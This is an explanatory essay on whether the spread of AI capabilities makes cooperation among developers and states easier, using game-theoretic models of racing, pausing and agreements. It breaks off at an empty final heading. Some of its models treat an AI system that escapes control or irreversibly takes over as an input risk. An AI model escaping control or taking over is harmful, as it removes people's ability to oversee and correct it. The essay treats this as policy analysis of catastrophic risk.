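# Whether the Spread of AI Capabilities Makes Cooperation Easier

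## What capability diffusion is and why it could help or hurt cooperation

Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from the leading developers to others. It can happen fast. In September 2024, the American company OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, yet four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released its own model, R1 (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

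Suppose a developer like OpenAI is about to train its next model. It would spend two extra months on safety testing if its rivals did the same, and it expects them to match the new model within four months. One manager argues that the company will soon lose its lead whatever it does, so it has little to lose by testing more. Another points out that two months of testing would use up half the lead. Both arguments have merit, and they are the source of the dispute over whether diffusion helps or hurts cooperation.

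Companies do face this choice. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Yet in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic warns of what may follow if one developer pauses while the others carry on: "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

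### Spillover, entry and convergence

Diffusion covers three changes that often happen together but can happen separately. Spillover is progress that a follower makes by drawing on the leader's ideas, outputs or released models. Entry is an increase in the number of developers at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Convergence means that rivals become equal in their own research capacity, mainly computing power and talent.

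An example with three developers shows the difference. Developer A leads and owns 100,000 chips. B and C own 50,000 each. B now has the capability that A reached four months ago, so its lag is four months. C entered the field late, and its lag is a year. If "near the frontier" means a lag of under six months, only A and B are near the frontier.

Suppose B starts training its models on answers collected from A's, and its lag shrinks to two months. Spillover has increased, but there are still two developers near the frontier, and A still has twice as many chips as either rival. Suppose instead that B's lag stays the same while C, through its own research and with the chips it already had, cuts its lag to five months. This is entry, because three developers are now near the frontier, although C copied nobody and no developer's research capacity changed. In a third case, B buys another 50,000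 chips. When B first switches them on, its lag is unchanged and C is still a year behind, but A and B have converged in research capacity. From then on, B could keep up with A, or pass it, without copying anything.

The distinction matters because the three have occurred to different degrees in the contest between the United States and China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in research at a few months and the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, which is a short lag without convergence. Spillover alone is unlikely to change the computing ratio much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a trick that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged, and judges that copying probably narrows the effective gap several times over without closing it. Entry has happened too.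 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's releases that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them.

Some spread needs no copying at all, because training gets cheaper for everyone. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an "access effect", by which more and more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", by which the same budget buys a better model than before. A particular capability can therefore reach dozens of developers while the lag behind the leader stays the same, since the leader has spent its own savings on something better. (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Good Authority interviewed about his work, uses "diffusion" in another sense, for how widely a country puts a technology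 to use across its economy. A country can do that well with models it did not build.)

Capabilities travel by several channels:

- **Publication.** Google described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- **Distillation.** A follower trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
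- **Movement of staff.** Researchers change employers and take what they know with them.
- **Theft.** Spies or hackers copy a model's trained parameters, or the methods behind it, from a developer's computers.
- **Open-weight release.** A developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it, as Meta did with the Llama models on which DeepSeek built some versions of R1.

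Sometimes a capability spreads just because other developers learn that it is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the first four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that an approach works, others put a lot of effort into it with far less fear of wasting their money.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt

Economists model the developer's choice as a race with a shared risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it usually becomes more likely as the gap widens. The disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as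 its rival's does. Each firm therefore gains from its own speed but exposes both firms to the risk of disaster.

Without the risk of accidents, AI developers might have no reason to cooperate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always develop safely can each expect 59 points, while two who always develop unsafely can each expect 68, minus any losses from accidents. If there are no accidents, both do better by developing unsafely. Once an unsafe player's overall chance of losing everything exceeds about 13 percent, both would do better by developing safely, even though developing unsafely still earns more points in each round.

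At that point the players may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the following payoffs to set out the reasoning of people who favor racing, which it goes on to reject. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of each player's payoffs matters.

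| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each gains by breaking it.

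Now suppose B needs only a few months to copy whatever A builds. Racing alone is then worth less to A, say 2.5 instead of 4.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the parties reach depends on what they expect of each other. Katzke and Futerman, who call the game a "trust dilemma" in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is already a stag hunt because of its dangers, even without diffusion.

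The payoffs in the table determine how much trust the parties need. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the rule that a developer should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, no degree of confidence is enough. In the stag hunt, A should hold back if it is more than 80 percent sure that B will. Spillover can lower that threshold further, since a developer that held back alone could become competitive again by copying its rival. If that raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, A needs to be only about 67 percent sure. The paper calls the two changes "low advantage", when a developer gains little from exploiting a cautious rival, and "low exposure", when it loses little from being the cautious one.

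The numbers in these tables are invented, but a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, shows how far the reward would have to fall under explicit assumptions. Two states compete to build superintelligence. A state that pauses takes full precautions but may still get there first. A state that races accepts a 15 percent chance that its system, should it win, escapes control. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. An uncontrolled system costs both states C. A state's expected payoff is

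P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own safety level and r its rival's, each equal to 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race.

If two equal states face a cost C of 1.2 and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper plots, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. When the winner takes everything (W = 1), racing alone yields a payoff of 0.55 and pausing together yields 0.50, so each state is tempted to break away and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When W is 0.7, racing alone yields 0.60 and pausing together yields 0.65. The incentive to break away disappears when W falls to about 0.85. Racing is still the better response to a rival that races, by 0.37 to 0.24 at a W of 0.7, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Pausing is the better choice regardless of what the rival does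 only if W drops below about 0.22.

The payoff from racing alone rises slightly when W falls, because the racer may lose and losing now hurts less. But its advantage over pausing together shrinks, and that advantage is what tempts a state to race. The result also depends on C, the cost of an uncontrolled system. For states that put C at 0.5, W would have to fall to about 0.58 before the game changed.

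In Roussel and colleagues' model, W covers several things, including the hostility between the states and how soon a win turns into military power, so a smaller W is not the same as more diffusion. A copy that arrives after the winner has used its advantage, for example, lowers W very little. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, whereas in practice diffusion brings the front-runners closer together. Askell and colleagues expect this to make cooperation harder, because each front-runner then has more to gain by exploiting a cautious rival. Diffusion can therefore push the payoffs both toward cooperation and away from it.

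A stag hunt does not guarantee restraint either. Fudenberg and Koh describe a race in which firms can react to each other over time. Of the two patterns, racing and holding back, only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only holding back is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger both are stable, so firms could hold back out of pure self-interest but may still race because each expects the other to.

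### What the parties could agree on

"Holding back" in the tables can refer to quite different agreements. The least demanding is a set of shared safety standards, under which developers would run the same tests and meet the same bar before a release, but compete freely on everything else. Askell and colleagues stress that cooperating on safety does not mean agreeing to stop competing in research.

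A shared limit on speed goes further. It might cap the computing power laboratories use for research while leaving them free to sell their existing models, which is how Parrack describes "pacing". It might also impose a wait before a new model can help build its successor. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a law requiring 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own.

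A verified pause would temporarily stop all frontier development, with inspections to confirm that everyone had stopped. Advocates of slower development, whose numbers grew in 2026, disagree about whether to pursue one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last.

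All these agreements call for restraint, which means developing AI more slowly or more safely than a developer would if it followed only its own interest. Under any of them, a developer could defect, meaning break the agreement, openly or in secret. That is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants outside evaluators to have employee-like access to each company before any limit on speed is set.

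Enforcement depends on whether the parties are firms or states. A country's courts and regulators can hold its firms to an agreement, though Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. No comparable authority can enforce agreements between states. Diffusion helps determine which kind of party an agreement must include. If three American firms hold a capability, Congress can regulate it. Once a Chinese firm has it too, an agreement needs the Chinese government, and after an open-weight release anyone with the right hardware can use the capability.

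Some, including Arbel and Tokson, argue that diffusion makes cooperation easier because a developer whose work leaks to its rivals has less to gain by racing. Such a developer cannot expect a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to give it lasting dominance over them. Others argue that diffusion makes cooperation harder because there are more parties to bind to an agreement and monitor, and because a leader with rivals close behind has no time to spare for caution. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) identifies this last danger in a neck-and-neck race between American and Chinese laboratories.

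## The case that diffusion lowers the stakes and weakens the race

Those who think diffusion helps cooperation argue that knowledge about how to build AI leaks, so no developer stays ahead for long, and a short lead brings little advantage. On this view, developers gain less from racing, and lose less by holding back, than it seems. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, make this case against the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls on the United States to win a race with China for "global dominance" in AI.

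### Why leads are short and win little

Arbel and Tokson's main example is OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek matched within four months. Researchers had long speculated that a model would gain new abilities if it computed for longer before answering, but nobody knew whether the idea would work at scale. The release of o1 showed that it did, so rivals could move their effort to an approach they knew would work. Arbel and Tokson conclude that "racing ahead often accelerates competitors rather than leaving them behind."

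Their other examples show leaks in several directions. OpenAI was still a small laboratory when it used the transformer to overtake Google. Some versions of R1 used Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" where engineers tried to work out DeepSeek's techniques. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes, which suggests that it had learned from OpenAI's outputs. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns that it blames on three Chinese companies. Arbel and Tokson expect a true race to add espionage, which is easier against private data centers than against classified government facilities.

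Google gave the transformer away, so that example shows little about what happens when a leader tries to keep a secret. R1 is better evidence because OpenAI did try to keep o1's methods secret. But the four months measure only the time between the two releases, and DeepSeek may have started work on reasoning models before o1 appeared.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) explains why followers can also afford to keep up. Doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a developer with a much smaller budget can still come close to the best model. Better training methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, so a follower that waits two years pays about an eighth of what the leader paid. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024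 DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that DeepSeek has now done that research, so anyone can build an equally good model for about $5 million.

Some technologies do not spread this way. Arbel and Tokson cite extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, and stealth aircraft. Leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades. Their leads depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that engineers cannot easily write down, none of which a rival can get from a paper or a model's outputs.

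The exception covers part of AI too, because frontier models need advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that before o1, much of the American lead rested on chips, data and capital. They argue that o1 shifted competition toward algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate and not only follow. But they also say policymakers may be right to seek a lasting lead through chip design, lithography, data centers and power plants. The first step of their argument is therefore more convincing for ideas than for the computing power needed to use them, where Parrack estimates that the United States is far ahead.

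Arbel and Tokson argue that a short lead wins little in military affairs because AI competition has no finish line. A new weapon gives its owner an advantage only until rivals with the means to build it catch up. To make the advantage permanent, the leader would have to use it before then to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. They regard that as a war of domination, far from what people normally mean by winning a race. They allow for one possible exception, AI that improves itself so fast that a short lead keeps growing.

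A lead has little commercial value if customers can easily switch to a competitor. Goldstein and Salib point out that a company can charge monopoly prices only for capabilities that no open-weight model has, and that followers soon match each advance. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for its o3 model, then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* compares AI companies to firms in a classic economic model that sell identical goods and undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that perform similarly, and routing software lets customers switch between them at almost no cost.

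But Narayanan and Kapur expect the companies to avoid this problem by selling products built around their models. A "digital worker" that spends years inside a customer's teams would learn so much about the business that the customer could hardly replace it. A developer might then use a lead of a few months to sign up customers who cannot easily leave, and profit from them long after its rivals have copied the model. Arbel and Tokson see strong arguments on both sides of whether market power will last.

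The third step is that if a leader's work leaks, speeding up helps its followers, so slowing down should hold them back. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applies this to China. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and weaker algorithms to steal. The leader would then lose less of its lead than the length of the delay suggests, though followers could still advance through their own research.

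If leaks discourage racing, however, they should have done so by now. Google published the transformer in 2017, and developers have hardly slowed down since. Arbel and Tokson answer that talk of a race can create one. Each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which invests more in response, whether or not there is anything to win. On this account, diffusion encourages restraint only when the parties recognize how little a lead is worth.

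### How much the contest matters in a model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster laboratories go when a head start improves their chance of a prize. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory picks a fixed share of its computing power for research into stronger models. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

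More research ends the takeoff sooner, but with diminishing returns. A laboratory that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes after about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is small because the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory has more chips for the later work.

Having capable models and training stronger ones are both dangerous, and safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all of them. Otherwise, each laboratory keeps a company worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership.

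The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. The winner is random regardless of speed if κ is zero, while the first to finish almost always wins if κ is very large. Gan's main case has three laboratories and a κ of 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

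Each laboratory tries to maximize

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B),

where H is the hazard that all the laboratories together build up over the takeoff, T is the month in which this laboratory finishes, r is its monthly discount rate and p is its chance of winning the prize. The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, for example, gives an H of 0.12 and an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

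Suppose three laboratories are level and one considers speeding up to finish a month sooner. Its payoff would arrive earlier, which is a gain of r, or 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning would also rise by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. Gan sets the prize at 3B, so a level laboratory's expected stake is 2B (a third of the prize plus its own company, worth B), and the better odds add 2.5 percent to that stake. For N level laboratories, the gain from better odds is κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, here one half.

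Against this, the laboratory weighs the extra danger. Let V be the amount by which H would fall if every laboratory took a month longer. One laboratory produces only 1/N of the total hazard, so by finishing a month sooner it adds V/N. It keeps speeding up until the extra danger equals the gain:

V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a racing laboratory requires before it will accept another month of delay. With Gan's numbers it is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25 percent. All the laboratories slow down together, so none falls behind, the full V counts, and the only drawback is the wait. Racing laboratories therefore turn down delays that would benefit them all.

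The two parts of the racing hurdle have different causes. Nr is higher than r because each laboratory ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. The larger part, κ(N−1)π, comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival, and is the part that diffusion could shrink. Both parts grow with the number of laboratories. The outcomes for three laboratories are as follows.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
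|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No contest (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even without any agreement, halving κ cuts the danger by about a third, nearly as much as a binding rule that may delay the finish by up to a year. The effect on who wins is fairly modest, since a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win 44 percent of the time instead of 55.

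Restraint also does less harm to a laboratory's chance of winning when κ is smaller. Suppose one of three evenly matched laboratories spends two extra months on safety testing while the others carry on. Its chance of winning falls from 33 to 30 percent with Gan's value of κ, but only to about 32 percent if κ is half as large.

Gan does not derive κ from the rate at which knowledge leaks, so we cannot use the model to calculate how much diffusion would halve it. Diffusion could plausibly lower κ because, as Gan notes, a head start may not settle who leads if customers can switch to a later model. Diffusion could also shrink the prize. Since the hurdle depends on κ multiplied by π, halving π has the same effect as halving κ, and the chance of catastrophe again falls to 49 percent. But π halves only if the prize falls by two thirds, from 3B to B. If products lock customers in, as Narayanan and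 Kapur expect, a head start could matter more. Doubling κ raises the research share to its limit of 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent.

Even in a much weaker contest, one laboratory's restraint would not be a substitute for a common rule. If one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule at the original κ, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring. In this version of the model, though, each laboratory keeps its findings private, so when one slows down, its rivals don't lose any findings to copy. Followers that depend on the leader, as the AI Futures Project describes, would slow down more.

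### What happens if every laboratory publishes at once

Gan also considers complete diffusion, in which every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. The laboratories then all work from the same knowledge and finish together, so each has an equal chance of the prize no matter how hard it works.

Publication slows the laboratories more than ending the contest would. If there is no contest but findings stay private, a laboratory that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add by speeding up together, so its hurdle is 3r. If it publishes everything, its extra research also brings the finish forward by only a third as much as the same effort by all three would. The benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, so the laboratory faces the same trade-off as it would under a common rule, and the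 hurdle falls to r. The laboratories then slow down on their own to a research share of 0.06 percent, with a takeoff of 69 months and a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Real releases fall short of complete, immediate publication by every laboratory in three ways. A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start until then, which restores part of the race. A laboratory that keeps some research private regains a reason to speed up. And published findings reach foreign rivals, who may publish nothing in return. Gan's racing model leaves out those rivals, although a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), includes knowledge passing from a leader to a follower. DeepSeek's R1 is an example of slower, incomplete diffusion. Complete publication would also need enforcement, because a laboratory could gain by withholding a finding. Laboratories would therefore need an agreement on openness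 instead of one on speed.

The AI Futures Project suggests using the same incentive on a smaller scale. Its proposal would require companies to spend part of their computing power, eventually perhaps 25 percent, on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but publication would make the distinction less important. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, a company might keep its best code out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less useful.

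### Where the numbers come from

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The main ones come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which assumes three leading companies, a full-speed takeoff of a year and a half, and a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger.

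Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and picks the κ that makes them choose to do so. A large role for the contest is therefore partly built into the model. With a danger this high, impatience and indifference to the other laboratories' losses account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent a month, so the contest must account for the rest. The calculation shows how much a head start would have to matter for laboratories to race that fast, not how much it matters in the actual industry.

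How much the contest contributes to the gap in danger between racing and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. Ending the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. If each laboratory first takes into account the full hazard from its own research, ending the contest afterward closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65 percent.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule now lowers the danger from 25 to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Ending the contest first closes 69 percent of this smaller gap, leaving the danger at about 10 percent. Averaged over the two orders, the share closed by ending the contest falls to 44 percent. Diffusion can still help, but each laboratory's indifference to the others' losses now explains more of the race than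 the contest does.

If the full-speed danger is below about 12 percent, laboratories in the model use more than half their computing power for research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. Unlike the danger in Gan's model, the survey estimates are not conditional on a fast takeoff, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, developers who put the danger that low could race hard even if they were certain a lead would win them nothing.

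### Racing without a prize

Developers might also race for profits that grow a little with every improvement, rather than for a single final prize. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this kind of race. In the model, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β, and safety knowledge grows at speed g, where a firm's full speed is 1. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

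Only racing is stable if the danger is below (1−g)(α−β), and only holding back is stable if the danger is above (1−g)α. In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

Below the lower limit, both firms earn more by racing together than by holding back together, even after allowing for the danger. They race for that profit rather than out of fear of losing, so they have no reason to want an agreement. People outside the firms who would also suffer in a disaster would want one, but the model leaves out their losses. Diffusion does little to remove the firms' motive to race, because they don't need a lead to profit from advancing together.

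Between the limits, both firms would prefer to hold back but may race anyway. In the illustration, the danger is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If its rival always races, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 when it races too and 0.3396 when it slows down until the rival catches up. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to keep it racing. Copying could lead it to slow down instead, because it would give up less by doing so if it expected to lose its lead anyway.

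*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes only from developing new technology. When the danger is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. Even with perfect information about each other, the two firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

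The objection is therefore strongest when developers consider the danger small or the profits large. Diffusion might reduce those profits too, if competition pushes prices down as Narayanan and Kapur describe. But they expect developers to earn better margins on products, and a steady income from products could sustain a race in which no lead lasts.

### Paying for safety that rivals can copy

Another objection is that leaks reduce what a developer earns from safety work. *Position* (2025), which proposes making AI companies publish small versions of their models, recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private actors invest too little in ideas because others can copy them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the point to AI safety. Exploratory research, which looks for new safety methods instead of refining old ones, costs a lot at the start and benefits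 competitors who paid nothing. The paper therefore suggests that companies probably do too little of it.

Copying could also weaken the commercial reward for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to firms, which bear costs if its system is unsafe. The firms pay more for a safer system, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety. A rival that offered an equally safe copy would compete that premium away. The paper finds that competition generally raises safety investment, but this is competition among the customer firms, which would not stop another provider from undercutting the first.

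AI companies' incentive to reduce risk is often weak to begin with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms fall on people outside the company, and that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals.

Gan's main results cannot capture this problem because they hold safety spending at 5 percent of computing power, but Gan's formula for safety learning gives an idea of its size. Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Cutting that share from 5 to 1.25 percent would therefore slow learning by a quarter. When Gan slows learning by that much, racing laboratories raise their research to the limit and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 89 percent. Halving κ lowers that chance by 26 percentage points, so a safety cut of this size could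 cancel a good part of the benefit.

Governments could make up for the weaker incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines raise safety investment but lower profits, while subsidies raise both at public expense. But more safety research would not replace a limit on speed. In Gan's model, laboratories that must spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety put all the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, it falls to 4 percent.

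## The case that diffusion makes restraint harder to agree and to keep

In Gan's model, a common rule reduces the danger far more than anything the laboratories do separately, but every laboratory has to accept the rule and keep to it. Each new laboratory is another party that can refuse the rule or break it later, and a shorter lag between the leader and its rivals leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. Either problem can arise without the other. If its only rival is close behind, the leader has one party to bargain with but no time to spare. A leader with nine distant rivals has plenty of time but must get all nine to agree.

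### Why numbers matter

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, is the classic account of how group size affects cooperation. When something benefits a whole group, each member weighs the full burden of contributing against only its own share of the benefit. Olson argued that in a larger group each share is smaller, so it is less likely that any member gains enough to provide the benefit alone. Larger groups are also harder to organize.

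Olson distinguished between two kinds of group, and the distinction matters for AI. Firms that hold back output to keep prices high are dividing a limited number of sales, so each new firm takes sales from the others. Companies that lobby for a tax cut welcome new members because one company's tax cut takes nothing from another's, so a large membership does much less harm in this kind of group.

The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied the question to states in "Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy" (1985). States deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a cheat by withdrawing their own cooperation. This requires them to identify the cheat, aim the punishment at it and have some reason to punish it even though doing so also hurts them. All three are harder when there are many states. In *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), Kenneth Oye added that a larger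 group is more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, or one whose government cannot control what happens at home.

### A repeated game with more players

Suppose that in every round each of N developers decides whether to hold back. A developer that holds back loses 1 unit of payoff and creates extra safety worth 1.5 units in total, shared equally among all N developers.

With two developers, one developer's restraint is worth 0.75 to each of them, and a developer that holds back gives up 1. If both hold back, each ends the round with 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A developer that cheats while the other holds back gets 0.75, because it benefits from the other's restraint and gives up nothing. If the other then races forever, and both get nothing from the next round on, the cheat gains 0.25 once and loses 0.5 in every later round.

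Whether that is worth it depends on the developer's patience, δ, which is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. If b is what each developer gains from one developer's restraint, cheating gains 1 − b now and loses Nb − 1 in each later round. Cooperation can last if

δ ≥ (1 − b) / ((N − 1)b).

With two developers, the threshold is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. What happens as others join depends on whether they divide the benefit.

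| Developers | Patience needed if a total benefit of 1.5 is shared | Patience needed if the benefit per head stays at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

Each new developer makes cheating more tempting if developers share a fixed benefit, but adds to what a cheater would lose if the benefit per developer stays the same.

AI safety is closer to the second case. If a disaster at one laboratory would ruin all of them, each laboratory's caution protects all the others, and protecting a newcomer takes nothing from the rest. A state also has its whole population to protect, however many other states there are. Companies are a mixed case because they also divide a market, and a company with a smaller share has less to lose. With Gan's numbers, a laboratory's expected stake falls from 2.5 times the value of its own company with two evenly matched laboratories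 to 1.3 times with ten. If b shrank in proportion, from 0.75 to 0.39, the patience needed would still fall, from 0.33 to about 0.17.

This answer assumes that each newcomer adds a danger that its own restraint would remove. In his main case, Gan instead divides a fixed total danger among the laboratories, so one laboratory's restraint achieves less as their number grows. But a company that trains its own frontier model seems more likely to add to the total danger than to take over part of another laboratory's share. If so, a larger group may be easier to hold together, but only because its members face more danger.

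Both columns of the table also depend on the assumption that a single breach ends cooperation for good. Ten laboratories would have good reason not to respond that way, because each one that races in retaliation also endangers those that kept their word. If they share a fixed benefit, a laboratory that cheats in every round gains 0.85 a round and loses 0.15 for each laboratory that retaliates, so at least six of the other nine must race to leave it worse off. If the benefit per laboratory stays at 0.75, one retaliating laboratory is enough to deter a reasonably patient cheat, which gains 0.25 a round from cheating and loses 0.75 from the retaliation.

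Olson's point about shrinking shares is therefore a fairly weak argument against AI agreements in particular. Oye's point about outliers is stronger. Suppose one of ten laboratories considers the danger slight and expects a benefit to itself of 0.05 from each laboratory's restraint. Even if all ten held back, it would gain 0.5 and give up 1, so it would refuse to sign. The more developers there are, the more likely that one of them thinks this way.

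The speed of AI progress also matters. Companies do not discount the future heavily from one month to the next, so impatience alone would rarely break an agreement. The bigger threat is that there may be no next round, because somebody has won or a disaster has happened. If we ignore impatience, a threshold of 0.63 means that cooperation fails once the chance that a round is the last exceeds 37 percent. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played only once, in which developers have less reason to cooperate.

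### When one party breaks the agreement

Even parties that mean to comply may fail to. If each party has a 95 percent chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 90 percent with two parties, 86 percent with three, and only 60 percent with ten. For ten parties to do as well as two, each would have to be about 99 percent reliable.

Real parties are not independent, since the same inspections may keep all of them honest and one known breach may set off others. The harm a breach does also varies. In Gan's three-laboratory model, the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent if all three laboratories follow the common rule, about 40 percent if one keeps racing, and 75 percent if all three do. One cheat therefore undoes about half the benefit of full compliance, and could undo all of it if a secret advance let the cheat win outright. The parties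 would want to monitor each other for this reason, and the cost of doing so may rise with their number.

### What one laboratory can do alone

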